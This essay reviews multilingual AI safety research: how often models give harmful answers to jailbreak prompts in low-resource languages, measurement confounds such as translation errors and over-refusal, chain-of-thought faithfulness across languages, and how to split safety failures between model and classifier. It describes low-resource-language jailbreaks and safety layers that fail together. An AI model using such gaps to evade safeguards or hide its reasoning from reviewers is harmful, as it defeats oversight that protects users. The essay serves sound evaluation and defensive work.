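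The 22 configurations that were least safe in English are weaker evidence than they appear, because they are not independent. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, and running one model at four temperatures largely repeats the same test. With one configuration per model, six of 16 models were least safe in English. If all ten languages were equally safe, chance would put English last for one or two of the 16. DeepSeek's overall failure rate is only about 3%, or nine or ten prompts out of 315, so one or two prompts could decide which language comes last.

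Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a set that other researchers had translated by machine, and again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to MultiJail. But the reversed group on XSafety had eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones than the group on MultiJail. English comes last for many models on both tests, but which models depends heavily on the prompts.

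Other studies have found a resource effect in some models but not others. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models on 100 harmful prompts in the 24 official languages of the European Union. Attacks succeeded more often in lower-resource languages for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, but the other three models showed no significant trend.

A model can also get a low failure rate by refusing too much. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer that question is still scored as safe. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts, so the study can't measure how selectively a model refuses. Grok may look safer in Bengali partly because it refuses more requests of every kind in that language.

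### Safe answers and failures to understand

Grok's low failure rate in Bengali would mean little if the model hadn't understood the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation or replying on an unrelated subject. It found such signs in about 4% of Javanese answers, 2% of Swahili ones and fewer than 1% of Bengali and English ones. Leaving those answers out changed each failure rate by less than a point, and the English rate stayed at least 6 points above the other three. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The English answer typically gave detailed help, while the one in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

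This shows that Grok understood at least part of the requests, but not that it understood them fully. The grader is instructed to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused would pass.

Results are quite different for weaker models and other languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, sorts answers into harmful ones, refusals, and deflections that are neither. Moving from English to an African language raised the harmful share in some models and lowered it in others, but deflections rose sharply in most. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) concludes that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension. But Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well in all three of the study's languages and still resisted the attacks.

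A table of failure rates can be badly misleading when a study omits this check. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on Olmo-32B succeeded 3.9% of the time in Amharic and 8.2% in Dutch. The lower Amharic rate more likely reflects the model's poor understanding of the language than better safety training. For Apertus-70B the Amharic rate is 9.0%, but this covers only an unrepresentative minority of answers, because the model repeats itself endlessly on most Amharic prompts and those answers can't be scored.

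Such faults can hide danger outside English as well as exaggerate it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models on WildJailbreak, whose prompts wrap harmful requests in long role-play stories. Refusals were 28 points higher in Bengali than in English for Llama-3.1-8B and 41 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. The answers that weren't refusals were also less harmful than in English, which suggests that the models were worse at following the story rather than more careful. The study also cut every answer off at 768 tokens. Many other languages need more tokens per word, so that limit removes more of the text, and a half-finished answer looks less harmful.

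A gap can remain after accounting for capability. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It excluded requests for song lyrics because the model can't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, whether or not it would refuse to reproduce copyrighted ones. On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate might be as high as 4%, but is very unlikely to be 9%. Measurement therefore doesn't explain the whole gap for this model, which is one of the three in which Aziz and colleagues found far fewer refusals in low-resource languages.

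### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

Zhang and colleagues asked every prompt ten times because a model may refuse at one attempt and comply at the next. They measured the inconsistency as entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of safe answers. Ten identical verdicts give 0, nine against one gives 0.47, and five against five gives 1. Entropy was higher in the low-resource languages, where more prompts drew a mixture of safe and unsafe answers.

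Two languages can have the same failure rate and very different risks, which weakens the sceptic's case. Suppose a model always gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 prompts in English and never to the other 90, while in Javanese every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer at each attempt. The failure rate is 10% in both languages. A user who tries each prompt ten times gets at least one unsafe answer to 10 prompts in English, but to about 65 in Javanese (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65).

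Inconsistent answers also raise a problem for the equation. A smaller α can produce mixed answers by making outcomes depend less on the model and more on chance, but the equation gives each prompt a single α for all languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used the answers of about 100 open models to translated questions to estimate difficulty and discrimination (their name for α) separately in each language. On maths in 11 languages, the ranking of questions by difficulty agreed moderately well between languages, at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking by discrimination scored only 0.19.

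If harmful prompts behave the same way, some of what Zhang and colleagues call τ may be a change in α. A prompt with θ − β = 2 has an 88% chance of a safe answer when α is 1. If α drops to 0.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 73%, the same as if α had stayed at 1 and τ were 1. This remains a suspicion because maths questions and harmful prompts are so different. Fitting a separate α for each language to the 1.9 million answers would test it.

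### Translation errors

Bad translation, the most obvious measurement problem to suspect, appears to explain little of the gap in general. Zhang and colleagues scored MultiJail's translations with four automatic measures and compared the scores with τ. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10. Squaring that gives 0.01, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translated prompts, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

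A few very bad errors don't show up in these averages. The native speakers judged 40 of the 945 prompts poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in 66 more, about 11% in all, although MultiJail is supposed to be a native translation. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps came from severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and only 43% of answers were safe. In Chinese, a prompt about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

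If the models took the Bengali question literally, they explained how to warm up a car, and labeling such an answer "unsafe" is a mistake in the test. The models may instead have guessed the original meaning from the mention of an alarm. Reading the answers would show which happened.

That one prompt also distorts a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and connect this with earlier evidence that models align physical concepts across languages less well than abstract ones. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0, the highest of any category. But the hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Without it, the average for theft would be about 2.1, slightly below the averages for bullying and discrimination. Weapons would still average 2.7, but that is the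 same as substance abuse and slightly below fraud, at 2.8, so the contrast between physical and abstract harms looks much weaker.

The 1% figure has limits of its own:

- Most of the translations were good, which leaves little variation in quality for a correlation to pick up.
- No native speaker rated the quality of the Swahili or Javanese prompts, so the results for those languages rest on the automatic measures.
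- A fault that runs through a whole language, such as stiff and formal wording, would raise γ rather than τ, and a comparison with τ would miss it.

Cultural mismatch may also explain some of the gaps. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of the 12 asks for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. Nobody examined prompts with small gaps for comparison, so mismatches may be just as common in those.

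Translation also causes problems in tests of ability. Dhar and colleagues checked which questions became harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the general difficulty of each language. On average, 48% of maths questions and 32% of general-knowledge questions shifted significantly in difficulty. The shares were highest in Swahili, at 63% and 69%. These figures show that a Swahili test and its English original differ in far more than language, but they count shifts in both directions, so they don't show that translation caused the lower average scores in Swahili.

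### Predicting failures in an unseen language

A good account of the causes should predict failures in data it wasn't fitted to. Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to nine languages, predicted the answers in the tenth, and repeated this for each language. The AUC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.701 for predictions that used only each model's general failure rate.

The procedure has no answers from the tenth language, so it can't estimate that language's γ, δ or τ. Dropping τ from the equation left the AUC at 0.875. The predictions depend on how safe the model is and how difficult the prompt is. This is good evidence for the sceptic, because it means the same models fail on much the same prompts in every language.

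The AUC of 0.875 depends only on how the prompts are ranked, so it could stay almost the same even if an unseen language made every prompt much harder and the failure rate soared. It therefore doesn't show that language has little effect on how often models fail. Three of the simpler methods in the comparison rely on past failure rates in the language concerned, so for an unseen language they could only guess, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Predicting from each prompt's average failure rate in the other nine languages would have been an obvious and fairer baseline, and might have come close to 0.875.

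Hiding a random fifth of the results instead raised the AUC to 0.94. That figure is inflated because the remaining results often included the same model's answer to the same prompt in the same language at another temperature. For an unseen family of models, a table of past failure rates for each prompt and language did better than the equation, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.834.

### Rankings that depend on the method

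An October 2026 study of 79 languages found that failures cluster in certain language families. However, nine of its ten models changed rank depending on which set of cases the failure rate covered.

Irrelevant replies alone could produce such a change. Suppose that, on 100 harmful prompts, model A gives 10 harmful answers, 30 refusals and 60 irrelevant replies, while model B gives 15 harmful answers, 80 refusals and 5 irrelevant replies. Across all prompts, A looks safer, with a harmful-answer rate of 10% against B's 15%. Among relevant replies only, the rate is 25% for A and 16% for B. The rate across all prompts is closer to the harm a user would meet today, while the rate among relevant replies is closer to what might happen once the developer improves A's ability in the language.

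The choice of grader can change which method ranks first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared eight attack methods, including putting the request in a low-resource language. A grader that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 such attacks as successes. A model trained to grade answers counted 94, and a third grader counted only 4. The low-resource attack came first of eight under two graders and last under the other. For Vicuna, an old open model, 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrases, but they don't help the attacker.

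Item response theory changes rankings too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 43% of configurations moved at least ten places when ranked by estimated safety (θ) instead of by failure rate. Since one model can fill four neighbouring places, a move of ten may mean overtaking only two or three other models. The method treats English as the reference language. When the model was refitted with each of the other nine languages as the reference, between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English, so the reversal remained. But some results do depend on the reference language. Any two versions shared only about 55 of their 100 largest gaps, so a developer planning to repair the 100 worst prompts would get a rather different list from each.

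### Languages and prompts in the benchmarks

No statistical method can correct for languages that a benchmark leaves out. MultiJail covers ten languages, but not Amharic, Yoruba or Burmese, where Aziz and colleagues found some of the lowest refusal rates. The reversal in English may well hold for Swahili and Javanese but not for languages that models handle much worse.

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali have safety benchmarks, usually because an institution invested in them. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely missing.

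Native speakers wrote all the prompts in eight of the 37 benchmarks. Two are entirely translated from English, two are entirely machine-generated, and the other 25 combine methods. Fully translated benchmarks are therefore rarer than the sceptic might expect, but the review counts benchmarks rather than prompts, and a combined benchmark could have nearly all its prompts translated or hardly any.

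*TukaBench* found more safety failures with prompts grounded in local culture than with direct translations from English, so translated tests may understate the danger to African users. More local tests are now appearing, including the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark of July 2026. Its 4,216 tests were selected from more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. Contributors wrote them in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages. Tests chosen from deliberate attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often models fail on ordinary requests.

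Prompts written by native speakers usually have no English counterpart, so researchers cannot calculate τ for them. They could solve this by taking one set of prompts written in Swahili and another written in English, having native speakers translate each set into the other language, and giving all four versions to the same models. If the models did worse on the translated version of each set, translation would explain the difference. If they did worse in Swahili regardless of the original language, they would have a real weakness in Swahili.

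## Written reasoning in low-resource languages

Most explanations of these failures are based on the assumption that every component gets worse as text in a language becomes scarcer. The reasoning that many models write before they answer, often called a chain of thought, is a good test of that assumption. People read it to check how a model reached its answer, but this is only useful if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it. A model might instead write a plausible argument that has no effect on an answer it has already selected.

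### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers measure faithfulness by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.98 after its reasoning. The researchers replace one word in the reasoning with its opposite, feed the altered text back and measure the probability of A again. If it is still 0.98, that word made no difference. If it has halved to 0.49, a drop of 0.69 in its natural logarithm, the answer depended on the reasoning.

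In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Half of the subjects, such as clinical medicine and world religions, mainly test knowledge, and the other half are mathematics and formal logic. The researchers measured each language's resources by its token count in CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text. The counts range from about 2.8 trillion for English to 43,000 for Yoruba.

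The table shows how the average drop in log-probability changes with each tenfold increase in text. A negative number means that, in languages with less text, answers depend more on the reasoning.

| Change to the reasoning | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
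| Reword the first three quarters | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, faithfulness rose as language resources fell in every test, and the rise was significant in all but the first. On reasoning questions, there was no significant rise, and keeping only the first third gave the opposite trend.

A direct comparison of English and Yoruba shows the same pattern. Among knowledge questions that a model could answer in both languages, altering one word of the written reasoning changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. At least in these models, then, answers follow the written reasoning more faithfully in the language with less text.

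The evidence depends heavily on Yoruba and Swahili, because the other six languages have fairly similar amounts of text. It also leaves out many failures. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, and the share varied greatly by model. The last three columns below give the correlation between faithfulness and the amount of text, and the difference between the two kinds of question:

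| Model | Usable Yoruba answers | Knowledge | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 4% | −0.49 | 0.07 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | −0.36 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | −0.51 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

The contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions is largest in the models with the fewest usable Yoruba answers. Faithfulness rose on both kinds of question in Gemma and on neither in Qwen. With Aya and Llama excluded, the one-word test still showed a significant rise on knowledge questions, but the contrast with reasoning questions was no longer significant. The contrast was more robust when dots replaced the reasoning, remaining significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

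### Recall and confidence

Resck and colleagues propose that models rely on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. In English, a model may recall which religion a festival belongs to and give that answer despite a mistake in its reasoning. In Yoruba it can retrieve fewer facts, so its answer more often follows its reasoning. A maths problem has to be worked out in any language, so a shortage of training data should make less difference to how much the model relies on its reasoning.

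On knowledge questions, altering a word in the reasoning lowered the probability of 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers, but the average size of those drops did not differ significantly between the two languages. More answers depended on the reasoning in Yoruba, as we would expect if the model can recall fewer of them. However, the 35% includes drops as small as about 1%, and far fewer answers changed. On world religions questions, about 10% of answers changed in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English.

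A simpler explanation, that near-certain answers are hard to move, accounts for little of the knowledge slope in the one-word test. When the researchers compared answers of similar confidence, the slope hardly changed, from −0.16 to −0.14. Confidence could have mattered because the models were more confident in English, where 93% of answers had a probability above 0.99, compared with 63% in Yoruba. Suppose a mistake lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1 in both languages. The probability would fall only from 0.999 to 0.998 for an English answer with starting log-odds of 7, but from 0.88 to 0.73 for a Yoruba answer with starting log-odds of 2.

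Confidence still tracks faithfulness closely across languages. The correlation between each language's average confidence and its average faithfulness on knowledge questions was −0.97. Within a language, the correlation was −0.01. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears or reverses inside each group. An invented example with 100 answers per language shows how it can happen:

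| | Sure answers changed by a mistake | Unsure answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Yoruba | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Within each language, unsure answers depend on the reasoning as often as sure ones do. The combined figures show unsure answers depending on it twice as often, but only because most of them are in Yoruba, where both kinds of answer depend on the reasoning more often. Low confidence therefore doesn't help someone checking a model's Yoruba answers find the ones where the reasoning matters most.

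Resck and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with their hypothesis, since a lack of knowledge across a whole language would produce it. That explanation seems insufficient, because models can also recall some facts and not others within a language. Their answers to English questions should therefore depend more on reasoning when they can't recall the fact. The null result may have arisen because the study measured confidence after the model had written its reasoning, when confidence may be high even for an answer the model could never have recalled. A better test would first have the model answer without any reasoning, then compare the questions it got right with those it got wrong, within each language.

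In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reach the answer to a maths problem before writing it. They gave three models increasing portions of their own reasoning and asked for the answer at each point. On school-level problems, the largest model was right about a fifth of the time in several high-resource languages before it had written any reasoning. The researchers also scored how early and how often each model reached the right answer before it appeared in the text. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, no model scored above 0.06 in any language.

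Part of the Swahili gap reflects lower accuracy, which the score does not adjust for. Even so, a model that can often solve an easy sum without written steps in English but not in Swahili would need those steps more in Swahili, just as it might when recalling a fact. The important factor may be whether the model can reach the answer without writing anything, rather than whether the question concerns knowledge or reasoning. Resck and colleagues' reasoning questions, which include college mathematics and formal logic, are probably too hard for small models to answer without written steps in any language.

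### The October 2025 tests on maths

An earlier study found more reliance on written reasoning outside English even in maths. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested eight reasoning models on school-level problems in 11 languages. They made the models reason in the language of the question, then removed a third of the reasoning or changed a number in its last sentence. These are the effects of changing the number for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1:

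| Language | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of accuracy lost | Answers that repeat the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 16% | 12% |
| French | 60 | 73% | 46% |
| Chinese | 64 | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 67 | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 33 | 73% | 60% |
| Telugu | −1 | −7% | 40% |

The model lost the same share of its accuracy in Swahili as in French. Its loss in points was half as large in Swahili because it started with lower accuracy, so the smaller loss doesn't show that Swahili is less sensitive. In Telugu, the model initially got so few problems right that we can learn almost nothing from the change in accuracy.

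Both studies have cases in which English answers depend least on the written reasoning. On maths, Resck and colleagues found no rise in faithfulness as resources fell, and the table doesn't show one either. The model's answers depended on the written reasoning more in the other languages than in English, but about as much in French and Chinese, which have plenty of text, as in Swahili.

Zhao and colleagues say models are consistently less likely to follow the wrong number in English, but this is clear only in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen versions of R1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version lost 84% of its accuracy in English, about as much as in French or Spanish. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, Chinese answers repeated the wrong number least often.

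The tests also measure somewhat different things. The last sentence of a maths solution usually states the result, so a model that repeats a wrong number from it may be copying the conclusion without using the earlier steps. Resck and colleagues changed a word anywhere in the reasoning, which tests the steps better but is noisier. Another model made the edits, and only about half of those in Swahili and Bengali changed a single word as instructed.

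### Faithful reasoning can be wrong

Written reasoning counts as faithful when the model follows it, even if a mistake in it leads to a wrong answer. On knowledge questions, Resck and colleagues found the highest rate of reliance on written reasoning in Yoruba, yet only 31% of the usable Yoruba answers across all subjects were correct, compared with 25% from guessing. High faithfulness makes the reasoning a better guide to why the model gave its answer, but doesn't make the answer more trustworthy.

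Zhao and colleagues measured the quality of a model's reasoning by swapping it between languages. A 14-billion-parameter version of R1 answered 87% of Telugu questions correctly when given the reasoning it had written for the Chinese versions, but only 40% of Chinese questions when given its Telugu reasoning. The model can evidently use good reasoning to answer a Telugu question, but it writes poor reasoning in Telugu. The swap can't show whether the model misread the Telugu questions or made mistakes later, because the Chinese reasoning started from Chinese questions and avoided both problems.

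Faithful reasoning can also be incomplete. Onyame and colleagues (2026), cited by Resck and colleagues, planted misleading hints in prompts in several languages and found that the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. An answer can depend both on every written step and on an unmentioned hint, so cutting or altering the reasoning would not reveal the omission.

### The language a model reasons in

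Even faithful and correct reasoning is useless to a person who needs to check it but can't read the language it is written in. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that models reason mainly in English whatever language the user writes in, which excludes anyone who can't read English. In a very small sample, *HealMed* (2026) found that a medical model reasoned mostly in Japanese on 7 of 9 Japanese questions but in English on all 7 Thai ones.

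Telling a model to use another language often fails. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 1,000 questions in Greek, a medium-resource language by the Common Crawl tiers. When they told the original model to reason in Greek, it used English on 72% of the questions and a mixture of scripts on the other 28%. They then fine-tuned it, first on Greek reasoning and later, in a separate version, on matched Greek and English examples. The table shows how often each version obeyed:

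| Version | Told to reason in Greek | Told to reason in English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on Greek reasoning | 98.7% | 0% |
| Trained on matched pairs | 98.5% | 44.8% |

Training on Greek reasoning replaced one fixed behavior with another. The matched examples restored some control over Qwen's reasoning language, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached 62.5% with similar training, but two Nvidia models still never switched to English when told to. All four models used the language of the question by default. A developer who needs the reasoning in a language other than the user's, so that reviewers can read it, would have to test each model.

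It is less clear whether reasoning in the user's language lowers accuracy. Zhao and colleagues forced models to do so by writing the first words of the reasoning for them. On general-knowledge questions in Yoruba, accuracy fell from 42% to 20% for one Qwen3 model, but only from 40% to 36% for a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Kirouane and Petrocheilos at first thought that reasoning in Greek lowered scores by 17.5 points. When they kept the questions the same and changed only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within chance. They also found that retraining one model with a different random seed changed its score by as much as 7.7 points, so small differences between single training runs mean little.

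Training a model to reason in the user's language usually works better than prompting it to. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, prompting alone lowered a model's score by 2.17 points on average, while adding training produced a gain of 2.02. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a Japanese case study, reports that a model trained to reason in Japanese matched English reasoning on most benchmarks but fell short on several. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a model of only 3.35 billion parameters on a mix of translated reasoning, English reasoning and ordinary multilingual instructions. It reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, although its reasoning examples covered only 45.

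English reasoning can also lose details of the original text. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that answers German questions from German documents. In one example, English reasoning turned the river Südask into "Sudask", while German reasoning kept the umlaut. Overall, though, the model did no better when forced to reason in German than when allowed to use English.

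Even when all users can read the reasoning, those who ask in different languages may get different explanations. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the steps that six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, wrote for the same problems in seven languages, using only pairs in which both answers were correct. The researchers scored how closely the steps matched in meaning, with 0 set at the level of unrelated sentences and 1 at that of close translations. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Steps for two English wordings of the same question matched more closely, so the change of language accounts for some of the difference.

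Comparing whole answers hides differences between their reasoning steps. When Sun and colleagues compared each pair of answers as a single block of text, similarity averaged between 0.77 and 0.86. But 52% to 67% of the pairs in the top quarter by that measure were outside the top quarter for matching steps, when chance alone would put 75% outside. None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the study can't show whether the steps diverge further in Swahili or Yoruba. Even for Hindi or Arabic, an auditor who has checked only the English reasoning doesn't know what reasoning users of those languages will read.

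## How to assign a failure to one part and measure concentration

When a system gives more unsafe answers in Amharic than in English, its developer has to decide which part to repair. A good first step is to test the model and the deployed product separately, as the Frontier Model Forum advises. If both do equally badly in Amharic, the classifiers around the model add no protection in that language. If only the model does badly, the classifiers are stopping its unsafe answers from reaching users.

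The general method is component substitution, which means replacing one part with a reliable version, holding the rest fixed and measuring again. Native speakers can label answers in place of a classifier or judge, and a passage known to contain the answer can replace the retriever's results. Replacing the model is harder, because no model handles Amharic as well as English. The nearest substitute is to translate the request into English, but the translator adds its own errors.

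In the joint test led by Singapore, a human reviewer's verdict replaced the automated judge's whenever the two disagreed (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Safeguards still tended to be slightly weaker outside English, so the judge's mistakes can't explain the whole gap in that test.

### Two parts and two orders

Suppose an unsafe answer reaches the user only if the model complies with a harmful request and the classifier then misses the answer. If the two events are independent, the rates multiply:

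| | Model complies | Classifier misses | Unsafe answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Another language | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Only the model's rate changes | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the classifier's rate changes | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The total rise is 19 percentage points. Changing only the model's rate adds 4 points, and changing only the classifier's rate adds 3. The other 12 points appear only when both parts get worse.

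The order of the changes determines which part is credited with those 12 points. Changing the model first raises the rate from 1% to 5%, and then changing the classifier raises it to 20%, so the model is credited with 4 points and the classifier with 15. In the opposite order, the classifier is credited with 3 and the model with 16. Averaging the two orders gives the model 10 points and the classifier 9. This average is called the Shapley value. It works for any number of parts, but each added part doubles the number of versions to test, from four for two parts to 256 for eight.

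These credits don't measure how much a repair would achieve. Restoring the model's English rate would cut unsafe answers from 20% to 4%, and restoring the classifier's would cut them to 5%. Because the effects are similar, a developer who can afford only one repair should probably choose the cheaper.

### Requests the model complied with

Multiplying the two rates is accurate only if the classifier misses harmful answers equally often for requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests in the second language and the model complies with 500. To measure the classifier separately, the developer gives it a harmful answer to each of the 1,000 requests, and it misses 400, which matches the 40% in the table. Multiplying the rates predicts that 20% of the requests lead to an unsafe answer. But if 300 of the 400 misses are on requests the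 model complies with, the actual figure is 30%.

Given only the separate rates, unsafe answers could get through anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time. Even in English, with two rates of 10%, they could get through 10% of the time instead of 1% if the classifier misses exactly the unsafe answers the model gives.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that layers fail together when they cannot process the same language. In its example, neither the classifier that checks requests nor the one that checks answers can parse Telugu written in another alphabet. It gives no measurements for this example, but an old experiment on speech translation measured a similar effect.

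Rayner, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, tested an English-to-Swedish system on 1,001 spoken queries about air travel. When the speech recogniser made a mistake, they replaced its output with a correct transcript. The next stage could analyse 89.5% of the queries the recogniser had got right, but only 63.7% of the corrected ones. Sentences that were hard for one stage tended to be hard for the other, so multiplying the success rates of all the stages overestimated the error rate, predicting 53.5% when the actual rate was 46.2%.

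Multiplying the stages' success rates underestimated how often the whole system succeeded, because the stages tended to struggle with the same sentences. Rayner and colleagues suspected that this happened because developers had built the stages on similar data. Models and classifiers built mostly on English text are also prone to failing on the same inputs. In a safety system, an unsafe answer gets through only when every layer fails, so if the layers share failures, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often unsafe answers get through.

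The developer should therefore measure the classifier's miss rate on the model's own answers in each language. The developer has to measure it again after replacing the model, because the new model will comply with different requests.

### Swaps across languages

Few published studies change one part of a system across languages while holding the rest fixed. Studies that swap both the model and the safety classifier, the two layers in the Forum's brief, are especially hard to find. The nearest examples concern how models read questions, split text into tokens and use tools.

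Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, looked at models that reason in English about questions in other languages. To replace the reading step, they began the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question. To replace the writing step, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on school-level maths, where it scored 96.5% in English:

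| Language | Unchanged | Reading replaced | Writing replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 31.7% | 90.1% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 70.9% | 89.3% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |

Averaged over both orders, reading accounts for 87% of the gap between Swahili and English, and writing accounts for 3%. Kang and colleagues assign the remaining 10% to reasoning, but they didn't replace the reasoning step, so that share includes anything else that went wrong. Reading accounts for 68% of the gap in Telugu, which is smaller than Swahili's, and only 22% of the gap in German, which is just 8.5 points.

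Supplying the correct English translation might also repair faults in the test. If a question lost a condition in translation into Swahili, the English text would restore it, and we would wrongly blame the model for a bad question. A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the main explanation in Swahili. GPT-4.1 translated the questions into English without seeing the original wording, and Qwen3-4B still scored 85.3%. But in Telugu, it scored 80.5% with these translations, compared with 87.7% with the supplied English. Either GPT-4.1 translated Telugu less well or some of the Telugu questions were faulty.

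This experiment can separate misreading from later mistakes, which exchanging written reasoning between languages couldn't do. However, it shows only which step failed, not why it failed. Qwen3-4B might misread Swahili because of its tokeniser, a lack of Swahili training text or both. The tests covered only maths and science.

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the controlled test that earlier studies of fertility lacked. For their main comparison, they trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each of 54 tokenisers, keeping the design, text source and number of training tokens the same. They then measured bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. A lower number means the model predicts the text better.

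Changing the tokeniser changed the score more than changing the random seed did in all 31 languages, so the tokeniser has an effect of its own. Scores varied more between tokenisers in languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52), and leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training data worsened its score in every case. But giving every language an equal share of that data worsened scores in the lower-resource languages, so a developer can't assume that more vocabulary for Swahili will help if the model still sees little Swahili text.

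Differences between languages made up 99.4% of the variation in the scores, but the tokeniser may still cause more than 0.6% of the failures. A Thai character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so bits per byte would differ between the two languages even if the model predicted both equally well.

*TokSuite* (2025), an earlier comparison of tokenisers, tested how well models handle surface changes to a text. Models with the same tokeniser were about equally robust at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The most robust tokeniser was trained only on English and had a vocabulary of just 32,000 tokens, but models using it scored lower on unaltered text.

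### Changing one language at a time

Researchers can also change the language of one input instead of replacing a part. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfil it. Each model decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately.

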